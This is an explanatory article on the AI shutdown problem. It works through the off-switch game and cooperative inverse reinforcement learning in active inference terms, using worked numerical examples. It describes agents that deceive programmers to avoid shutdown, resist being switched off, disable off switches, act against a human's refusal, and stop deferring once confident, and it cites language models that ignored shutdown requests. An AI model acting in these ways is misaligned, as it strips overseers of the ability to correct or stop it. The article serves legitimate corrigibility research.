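# Does an active inference agent keep deferring to humans once it is sure what they want?

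## What does it mean for an agent to defer because it is uncertain?

In research on AI safety, an agent defers when it lets a human decide whether its proposed action goes ahead, although it could act without asking. An agent is any system, such as a robot or a piece of software, that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. One influential proposal gives the agent a reason to defer by leaving it uncertain about what people want. The human knows something the agent does not, so asking is useful. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, describes agents that weigh reaching their goals against reducing their uncertainty. This makes it a natural setting for studying the proposal and its weak point, which is that the agent can become certain and lose this reason to defer.

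### The shutdown problem

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct. It can't bring coffee once it is off, so leaving the off switch working carries a risk that disabling the switch would remove. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes one of its co-authors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

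The "shutdown problem" is the task of building an agent that stops on request, does not interfere with the request, and is otherwise good at its job. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that rewarding the agent for shutting down can give it a reason to prevent shutdown if the reward is too small, or to cause it if the reward is too large. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from carrying on with its task and 0 from shutting down, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. Leaving them alone has an expected utility of 5. Deceiving them lowers the utility of the task to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives them. If the reward for shutdown is raised to 20, leaving the programmers alone gives 15. A trick that lowers the utility of the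 task to 9 and raises the chance of a press to nine in ten gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. A reward of exactly 10, the value of the task, removes both incentives, but it also makes the agent indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to put any effort into keeping the button working.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the coffee argument skips a step. Survival may help an agent with one of its goals and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't infer that an agent will resist shutdown without assumptions about all of its goals and their weights. This is a fair objection to the claim that capable agents in general will resist, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has only one goal by construction. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*,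 inserted shutdown requests into the work of seven current language models, which failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the setting.

### An agent that does not know what people want

Thorstad's objection points towards a different design, which Russell has set out in three principles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates them. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

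*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique that infers a reward function, or scoring of outcomes, from someone's behaviour. A robot that adopted the inferred function as its own would pursue the wrong goal. For example, after watching people drink coffee in the morning, it would want coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot always aims for the human's reward. The human and the robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. That reward depends on a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior, a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the robot can revise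 its beliefs about θ during play. Researchers also call this an assistance game.

An example in the same paper shows how a robot can use a human's behaviour as evidence of what she wants. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02 rather than the 1.00 she would get from one of each. But suppose the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and assumes she chose as she would have alone. When it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half, which makes its average estimate 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. Those are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She therefore does better to make one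 of each, provided the robot takes this to mean that she values the two items almost equally. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Because they share the same reward, she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her, without the designers having to program either behaviour.

Uncertainty alone would not make an agent defer. If an agent can never learn more about its reward function, it may as well replace the candidate functions with their average and behave exactly as if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this point in their work on the off switch. Uncertainty changes the agent's behaviour only when the agent can also learn more.

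An agent that is uncertain what a human wants can learn from the human's attempt to switch it off. A human who reaches for the switch has probably noticed something wrong, whereas a lightning strike that cuts the power is no sign that the plan was bad. For an agent that aims at what the human wants, the attempt is evidence that its current plan is worse than it had supposed, and stopping becomes the better choice by its own standard. Thorstad takes the lesson of CIRL to be that a request to shut down should raise the agent's probability that carrying on will end badly, and that a sufficiently alarming request should make it prefer to stop. The agent needs no special rule of obedience, and no reward for stopping that someone has to set at exactly the right level.

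### Active inference from the beginning

Active inference treats probability as degree of belief. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, illustrates this with a teacher who writes a whole number between 1 and 100 on the back of a blackboard. A student who has not seen it gives each number a probability of 1/100. When the teacher turns the board round and shows 57, the student's probability for 57 rises to 1 because the student has learned what the number is, although it was 57 all along.

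Most evidence is less decisive than that. De Vries's second example is a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects 95% of cases but also gives a positive result for 15% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 1,485 also test positive. So the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease is 95/1,580, or about 6%. Bayes' rule generalizes this calculation by combining a prior belief with the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to give an updated belief, the posterior.

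In the medical example, whether the patient is ill is a hidden state, because nobody sees it directly, and the test result is an observation. The prevalence of the disease and the error rates of the test together make up a generative model, which is a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations. An active inference agent has a model like this of its whole environment, including how its own actions change the hidden states. In realistic environments, updating beliefs exactly takes too much computation, so the agent approximates the update by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, but the cases that matter for deference are small enough to work out exactly.

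A policy is a sequence of actions the agent could take. To choose among policies, the agent needs goals. Most learning agents receive a numerical reward, but an active inference agent has a probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preferences and usually written C, which gives high probability to the outcomes it is meant to bring about. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how designers should specify this distribution. This gap is a problem for anyone who hopes to use C to make agents safe.

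The two ways of writing goals are closely related, because the logarithm of a probability can serve as a utility. If C gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first outcome's utility is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) use this correspondence to show that the goal-seeking part of active inference amounts to maximising expected utility. An agent hardly cares which outcome occurs when C is nearly flat, and its preference for one outcome strengthens as C becomes more sharply peaked there.

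The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and lower is better:

G = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is the average of ln C over the outcomes the agent expects from the policy. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects those outcomes to change its beliefs about the hidden states. Information is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy has low expected free energy if it is likely to lead to preferred outcomes, give the agent new information, or both.

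A commuter choosing between her bicycle and a new bus line illustrates pragmatic value. She strongly prefers to arrive on time, so C gives 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late. Her bicycle gets her there on time in 95 cases out of 100, and the bus would do so in 80. The pragmatic value is −0.22 for cycling and −0.54 for the bus, so she should cycle if only pragmatic value counts. An example for epistemic value is the old joke about someone who has lost their keys at night and searches under the street lamp. Da Costa and colleagues use it to illustrate a preference for unambiguous observations. Looking under the lamp settles whether the keys are there. If the odds were even beforehand, that look yields 0.69 nats of information, while a look into complete darkness yields none.

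The two terms can favour different actions. Suppose the commuter's 80% for the bus is a mixture: either the line is never late or it is late 40% of the time, and she thinks the two equally likely. One ride would then give her about 0.16 nats of information about the line. She already knows her bicycle's record, so she would learn nothing from cycling. The bus scores G = 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.38 against 0.22 for the bicycle, so she still cycles. If she cared less about punctuality, with C at 0.7 and 0.3, the bus would be only 0.13 worse on the pragmatic term. The 0.16 nats would outweigh that, and she would try the bus.

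The formula for G is less settled than its wide use suggests. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) identify four formulations in the literature and ask whether they all follow from one definition. They found a definition that yields all four, but it has no known justification and restricts which preferences over observations an agent can have. A second definition has a justification but yields only two of the four, and neither is the split into pragmatic and epistemic value. Results that rest on this split therefore apply to agents built to use it, but not necessarily to other active inference agents.

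Precision is the inverse of variance. A bathroom scale whose readings have a variance of 4 has a precision of 0.25, and a better scale with a variance of 1 has a precision of 1. For choices among separate options, precision means the sharpness of a distribution. In the model in *Precision and False Perceptual Inference*, infinite precision makes observations follow from hidden states without error, and zero precision makes them pure noise. Choices also have a precision. An active inference agent typically converts its scores into probabilities, with lower G giving a higher probability. On the standard conversion, the punctual commuter would cycle with a probability of only 0.54. Multiplying both scores by ten before converting them raises this to 0.84. It doesn't change how she ranks the options, but it makes her follow the ranking more consistently. An agent has several such settings, and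 they may affect deference in different ways.

CIRL can be described in these terms fairly easily. The parameter θ, which represents what the human wants, becomes a hidden state in the agent's generative model, called here the preference state. The human's words, choices and vetoes are observations that depend on θ, and C favours outcomes that are good for the human, whatever θ turns out to make good. The agent's own goal is then fixed, but it does not know which actions serve that goal until it learns about θ. Asking a human can lower G by preventing a bad action and by giving the agent information about the preference state. Active inference does not require this modelling choice. An active inference agent could equally well have a C that favours coffee, and it would then have the same reason as the coffee robot to guard its off switch.

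### Deference and corrigibility

Deference is narrower than corrigibility, though the two are easy to confuse. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

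An agent can defer on every action and still fall short of this. It might submit each plan for approval with a misleading description. It might wait for approval of its own actions but build a second agent that acts without approval. Or it might accept a veto on anything it proposes but resist any change to how it interprets vetoes.

That last possibility is the basis of an early doubt about the whole approach. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers have told it to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, but have left it uncertain about what produces satisfaction. The programmers assume that they can always voice their displeasure. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. When the programmers try to turn it off to stop it drugging people, they should expect it to resist. It is uncertain only about which drug works better, so their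 protest gives it no reason to question whether satisfaction was the right target. Uncertainty about preferences may therefore produce deference on the questions the agent regards as open, but much less on others. It still makes sense to study deference first, because an agent that will not wait for a verdict on a single action is unlikely to accept correction of its goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to defer to two sources: uncertainty about what the human wants, and the assumption that the human is good at choosing accordingly. But learning about θ is part of such an agent's purpose, and it learns more from every answer it gets and every choice it watches. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot facing an irrational human has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants. In an active inference agent, epistemic value gives a further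 reason to ask, but only while there is something left to learn.

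## How does the off-switch game read in active inference terms?

The robot's incentive to defer comes from its own uncertainty and the human's good judgement, and the off-switch game defines both precisely. The game is a one-round model with one human, one robot and one action that the robot could take. The action's value to the human, U, may be negative. As in CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows U, while the robot, which aims at whatever is best for her, has only a probability distribution over it.

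The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which is worth U, and disabling the off switch is one way of doing this. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which is worth U, or switch it off, which is worth 0. In this model, deferring means choosing the third option.

Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, which Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a human called Alice and an assistant called Rob. Rob thinks booking an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. If Rob asks first, and Alice approves exactly when the booking is good for her, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth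 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the result is worth 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference Δ, the incentive to defer. If π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action of value U, then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot compares waiting with the better of its two alternatives and should wait if Δ is positive.

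### When the human is rational

Theorem 1 of the original paper covers a rational human, who approves when U is at least zero and refuses otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The proof compares waiting with each alternative. If the action is good, the human approves it, so waiting and acting at once lead to the same result. If the action is bad, waiting avoids a loss. Waiting therefore beats acting by the probability that the action is bad times the average loss, which for the hotel is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Similarly, waiting beats switching off by the probability that the action is good times the average gain, or 0.6 × 30 = 18. Δ is the smaller of these two numbers.

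The argument holds as long as the robot is not completely certain. In Neth's second version of the example, the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but now gains only half a unit by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a classic result about the value of information. Neth presents that result in the form that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by receiving free information before it decides, because it can ignore the information and choose what it would have chosen anyway. On this reading, the human's verdict is free information about whether U is positive.

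The verdict has this value only because it depends on U. Suppose the human presses the switch with some fixed probability, however good the action is. Waiting is then worth a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two. So, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that models the human this way never strictly prefers to wait.

Even a rational human's judgment can be a poor guide if the robot knows something that she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a human who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and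 5 on version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0, for a payoff of −1, while code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, for a payoff of −5.

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can get 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So in the best joint plan the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human reasons without error. Garber and colleagues also prove a more general form of Theorem 1, which says that always waiting is part of some optimal plan if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the situation. They note that asking must also carry no penalty.

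### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask us to imagine a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. She is almost perfectly rational when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when it is very large. With β = 10, she approves an action worth 40 with probability 0.98, one worth 10 with probability 0.73, and one worth −10 with probability 0.27.

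Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer to a fallible human when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(correction)

A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction is a refusal. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction is an approval. The term |μ|Pr(correction) is the average utility the robot would lose through corrections if they were unrelated to the action's actual utility.

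The other term measures how much the human's judgement is worth. The derivative dπ/dU is how much the probability of approval rises per unit of value, so its average shows how closely her verdicts follow U. This average is multiplied by σ², so her judgement counts for more when the robot is less certain. If her verdicts tend to go against her interests, the average derivative is negative and the robot should not wait.

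The proof uses the fact that, for normal distributions, σ²E[dπ/dU] equals the covariance between the action's value and its probability of approval. The formula for Δ holds for any belief, including Rob's, when it is written with this covariance. With a rational Alice, the covariance is 18 − 10 × 0.6 = 12. Random refusals at the same rate would reduce the expected value by 10 × 0.4 = 4, so Δ is again 12 − 4 = 8. If Alice tossed a coin, the covariance would be zero and her refusals would reduce the expected value by 10 × 0.5 = 5, so Δ would be −5 and Rob should book without asking.

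### The game as an active inference model

The translation below is our own derivation from the published game and the standard quantities of active inference, not a published result.

As in the active inference version of CIRL, the preference state θ is hidden and the human's verdict is an observation. U becomes a function of θ, and the robot's distribution over U becomes a belief about θ. In the hotel example, we can let θ be the value of the booking to Alice.

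The human's policy π connects the two by giving the probability of approval for each possible θ. For instance, if a rational Alice refuses, Rob rules out every value above zero, and his belief becomes uniform between −40 and 0.

The prior preferences C assign an outcome of value U a log-probability of κU plus a constant, where the preference precision κ converts units of value into nats. The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. It changes every policy's score equally, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, similarly give a simulated agent preferences of 4 nats for a reward and −4 nats for a penalty.

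As in the original game, the agent observes the verdict but not the value of the result. Acting at once and switching off therefore teach it nothing about θ, and only waiting has epistemic value. The expected free energy of each option is, up to the constant,

G = −κE[U] − (expected information about θ)

Suppose κ is 0.1 in the hotel example. Booking scores −1.0 and doing nothing scores 0. Waiting scores −1.8 on the pragmatic term. Alice's answer, with odds of 60 to 40, also provides 0.67 nats of information, which brings the total for waiting down to −2.47, the lowest of the three.

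Theorem 1 carries over directly. When the human is rational, waiting has the highest pragmatic value, by the original proof. It is also the only option with epistemic value, so both terms favour waiting if the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

C usually ranks observations, as in the version of G that Champion and colleagues label information gain and pragmatic value. In this formula, C has to rank outcomes that the agent doesn't see, because the agent observes only the verdict. If C ranked verdicts, the agent would aim for approval itself and would have a reason to describe its proposals misleadingly.

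Champion and colleagues show that preferences over observations don't always correspond to preferences over hidden states. In their example, each of two hidden states produces its own observation with probability 0.6 and the other state's observation with probability 0.4. The agent's preference distribution over observations, C, gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For preferences over hidden states to produce these figures, the states would need probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. We can read this as an off-switch game with a human who errs 40% of the time. Even an agent that wanted nothing but good actions would expect her approval only 60% of the time, so a target of 80% approval doesn't correspond to any preference about her interests.

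### The two-outcome example

A smaller version of the game has most of the same relationships between confidence, error and deference. The action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The human gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad.

Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the agent waits, the action is good and wins approval with probability p(1 − ε), for a gain of 1. It is bad and wins approval by mistake with probability (1 − p)ε, for a loss of 1. All other cases end with the agent switched off. Waiting is therefore worth

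p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε

This exceeds zero when ε is less than p, and it exceeds 2p − 1 when ε is less than 1 − p. On pragmatic value alone, deferring is best exactly when ε is below both p and 1 − p. The smaller of the two is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. So the agent should defer when the human is less likely than the agent to make a mistake, and Δ is the difference between their error rates.

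Suppose an agent is 70% confident in its action and the human errs 10% of the time. With κ = 1 and the constant left out, the three options score as follows.

| Option | Expected value | Information about θ (nats) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Propose and wait | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.92 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting would win on expected value alone, and the information more than doubles its lead over acting.

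This lead depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never sees how its action turned out. If it did, acting at once would reveal θ completely and provide 0.61 nats of information. Waiting would provide only 0.44, because after a refusal the agent would never find out whether the human was right. Waiting's lead over acting would fall from 0.52 to 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about the objective. With other sources available, a robot might disable the switch, learn about the objective from them and then decide.

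Epistemic value can also make the translation differ from Theorem 2. Suppose a human gives the wrong verdict 90% of the time. An agent that knows this learns as much from her as from someone who is right 90% of the time, because it can reverse her verdict. But if it waits, it has to obey her. With p at one half, waiting has an expected utility of −0.4, so an expected-utility maximiser would not wait. Her verdict still provides 0.37 nats of information, so for an active inference agent with κ = 0.5, waiting has an expected free energy of −0.17, compared with 0 for each alternative. The agent minimises expected free energy, so it would defer to her.

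The formula p − ε also follows from a more general analysis. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that a human who makes random errors is not a proper player in the game-theoretic sense. There are only two verdicts, so they treat each error as the rational choice of someone with exactly opposite preferences. This lets them drop both the normal distribution and the particular error curve. The robot's best choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of these cases. Waiting is worth

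Pr(good) × Pr(right verdict if good) × (average gain) − Pr(bad) × Pr(wrong verdict if bad) × (average loss)

The theorem as printed has the probability of a right verdict in both products, but the proof has the correct version.

When the agent already leans towards acting, only wrongful refusals can make deference worse than acting alone. In the hotel example, booking without asking is worth 10, and waiting is worth 18 if Alice makes no mistakes. If she refuses 45% of the bookings she would have liked, and makes no other errors, waiting is worth 9.9, so Rob does slightly better to book without asking. If she instead approves 45% of the bookings she would dislike, waiting is still worth 14.4. Even if she approved every booking, waiting would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking.

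With more than one robot, comparing error rates may no longer be enough to determine whether a robot defers. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two robots that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. The robots are unsure which of two games they are in and assign a probability to the human choosing rationally. Removing one robot reduces the model to the off-switch game. In one version, the robots think each one's best move may depend on the other's. The computed equilibria then include regions where a robot becomes more likely to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational.

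### Where the uncertainty has to be

Uncertainty about goals can be placed in either θ or C in active inference, but only placing it in θ reproduces the off-switch game. C describes what the agent favours, not what it believes about human preferences. Flattening C therefore only makes the agent indifferent, even though a spread-out distribution often represents ignorance in other contexts.

Sajid and colleagues simulated such an agent on a small frozen lake, with a frisbee in one of two squares and a hole in the other. Reaching the frisbee scores 100. When the frisbee and hole stayed in place, an agent that preferred the frisbee averaged 99.9, while the agent with a flat C averaged 50. Finding either one reveals where the other is, so the agent with a flat C had no reason to choose between them.

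In the off-switch game, a flat C means that κ is zero and the value of the action drops out of G. The agent would still wait for the verdict, but only because no other option is informative. An observer might mistake this for deference. Once the agent had nothing left to learn, it would be indifferent between waiting, acting and switching off, even if it knew that the action was harmful.

A more sophisticated approach lets the agent learn C. Sajid and colleagues do this with a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect counts how often each outcome has occurred. The more often the agent experiences an outcome, the more it comes to prefer that outcome, so this would be a poor way to learn what someone else wants. In some of their simulations, the agent kept falling into a hole early on, learned to prefer holes, and eventually headed straight for them. Sajid and colleagues consider this a success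 by the standards of active inference, because the agent settles into a consistent pattern of behaviour.

Suppose a robot with an off switch follows the same scheme. It starts with a count of one for finishing its task and one for being stopped, then finishes eight times and gets stopped twice. The counts are now nine and three, so C gives 0.75 to finishing and 0.25 to being stopped. One more press of the button would change these to 0.69 and 0.31, and so would a power cut. The robot would be slightly less averse to being stopped, but it would have learned nothing about whether its plan was bad.

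This robot has no reason to protect the button. Disabling it guarantees that the task gets finished, which has a pragmatic value of ln 0.75, or −0.29. If the robot leaves the button alone and expects a press with probability 0.2, the pragmatic value is 0.8 × ln 0.75 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or −0.51. Whatever the counts, the value of leaving the button alone is a weighted average of two fixed values, so it can never exceed the higher one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get the same result when they model the human as pure chance. An agent that learns C may also be curious about outcomes it has rarely met, including being stopped, but this curiosity fades as the outcome becomes familiar.

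The agent can treat the button as evidence only if its model contains a hidden state that affects both the value of the action and the human's decision to press. In the translated game, θ is that hidden state, so C can stay fixed and quite sharp.

### Learning from a verdict without obeying it

Neth doubts that uncertainty guarantees deference even when the agent is uncertain about the right thing. He argues, in part, that the comparison with Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and agents that follow them may refuse free information because it might mislead them. An agent that suspects it might update wrongly can also have reason to refuse. Neth thinks most real systems would be justified in this suspicion, because exact updating is computationally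 intractable.

This argument applies to active inference in a modified form. The epistemic term rewards information for its own sake, which makes the agent less likely to avoid it. But real active inference agents only approximate Bayes' rule, as Neth expects of AI systems generally, and the usual calculation of epistemic value assumes that the agent will interpret the evidence correctly. An agent that allowed for its own mistakes would need a different calculation, and might then decide that some questions aren't worth asking.

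Neth's other argument needs no unusual decision theory. Suppose, as before, that Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but that her answer misrepresents her preferences with probability ε. She could be deceiving herself, or Rob could mishear her. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, compared with 40 for booking outright, so Rob does better not to defer if ε is more than about 1.2%. For any ε above zero, the same is true once Rob is confident enough.

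Good's theorem still holds here, because deferring means obeying Alice's answer as well as learning it. If ε is 2%, asking and obeying is worth 39.7. If Rob could instead hear the answer and then decide for itself, a refusal would lower its probability that Alice wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%. But she stands to gain 45 on average if she does want it and to lose 5 if she doesn't, so booking would still be worth 2.8. Rob would book whatever she said, so asking would be worth exactly 40, the same as not asking, and an expected-utility maximiser would have no preference between the two.

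Epistemic value gives an active inference agent a reason to ask Alice but not to obey her, because her answer provides the same information whether or not the agent intends to obey. Given a free choice, the agent would ask, update its beliefs and then book the hotel against her wishes. The original game rules this out by giving the robot no move after the human's verdict. Outside the game, designers would have to enforce that restriction in some other way, or rely on pragmatic value to make obedience the better choice.

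Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore a refusal that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But he worries that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If Rob's willingness to defer depends on its prior over those preferences, designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is any easier.

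## What happens to deference as the agent grows confident?

If the designers get the prior right, the agent's beliefs about θ become sharper and more accurate as evidence comes in. Neth's worry then doesn't arise, but the agent's incentive to defer still shrinks. Waiting helps only because the human might prevent a mistake, and a confident agent expects to make very few.

### The certain agent

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address complete certainty in a corollary to their first theorem. If the robot puts all its probability on a single value of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

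To see why, suppose the robot knows that the action is worth 10. Acting at once yields 10, and waiting yields 10 times the probability that she approves. Waiting can at best equal acting, and does so only if she is sure to approve. If the robot instead knows that the action is worth −10, switching off yields 0, while waiting yields −10 times the probability that she approves by mistake. Again, waiting can tie but never win. (The formula for Δ printed with the corollary swaps these two cases, but the conclusion stands.)

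A tie between asking and acting without asking is a weak basis for safety. Like the indifferent agent that Soares and colleagues describe, the certain robot has no reason to disable its off switch or to keep it working. An active inference agent that converts its scores into probabilities would be as likely to act without asking as to ask. The tie also breaks as soon as the robot gives any probability to the human's verdict being wrong.

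*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from her message. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

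The corollary applies when the agent is certain of the action's value, which takes more than knowing what the human wants. Rob might know that Alice cares most about quiet, but not that the hotel is next to a building site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still lack some fact that she has, and choose something she knows to be disastrous. So an agent that has learned θ in the narrow sense of her tastes can still have a reason to ask. But Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer to her.

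### How quickly the incentive falls

Real agents approach certainty without reaching it, so the size of the incentive on the way there matters. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the human is rational. Waiting's advantage over acting is again the probability that the action is bad times the average loss, which for a normal distribution with a positive mean μ is

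Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point. With μ = 1, the formula gives the following values.

| σ | Probability that the action is bad | Average loss if bad | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.056 | 0.0000018 |

Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 divides the incentive by about 20, and halving it again divides it by more than 2,000, because bad outcomes become rarer and milder as the belief narrows. Δ never reaches zero, so by Theorem 1 the robot should still wait, but at σ = 0.25 waiting gains it less than two millionths of a unit.

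The original game has no penalty for asking, but in practice a question takes up someone's time, and the action may be worth less if it comes late. Suppose asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, one hundredth of the action's expected value. The robot then stops asking when σ falls below about 0.58, although it still sees a 4% chance that the action would harm the human. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 only lowers that threshold to about 0.41, where the chance of harm is 0.7%. In Neth's version of the hotel example where Rob is 90% sure, asking gains Alice half a unit, so Rob should book without asking if the question reduces her payoff by more than that.

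*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) includes a penalty for asking. A warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf and knows that a fast grasp will probably topple the stack. It must either go ahead or ask its supervisor, who can't see the damage. The grasp has an average value of −840 for one type of supervisor, but the robot doesn't know whether its supervisor is that type. Asking carries a penalty of 100. Even if the supervisor always responds to a question by stopping the grasp, the robot should ask only if it gives that type a probability above about 12%, which is the penalty for asking (100) divided by the loss that asking would prevent (840).

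The robot may stay silent even above this threshold. If the supervisor doesn't take a question as a warning, she relies on her own estimate of a 30% chance of danger. At those odds the grasp is worth 49 to her on average, so she would approve it. The robot predicts this, so it grasps without asking to avoid the penalty for asking, and it topples the stack.

Some recent assistants make this trade-off deliberately. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that asks a question only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds that of acting. On a household planning task it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system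 that always asked, by around 6%. A language model simulated the users, and the assistant asked for clarification rather than permission. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent that asks less can serve its user better. The paper also reports that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, which would be worrying if longer reasoning made them more confident without making them more accurate.

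### When the confident agent doubts the human

If the human sometimes errs, the agent stops deferring before it is certain what the human wants, even when asking carries no penalty. In the two-outcome example, the advantage of waiting over acting is the agent's error rate minus the human's, 1 − p − ε. The table shows the case where the human errs 5% of the time.

| Confidence (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
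|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.04 | 84% |

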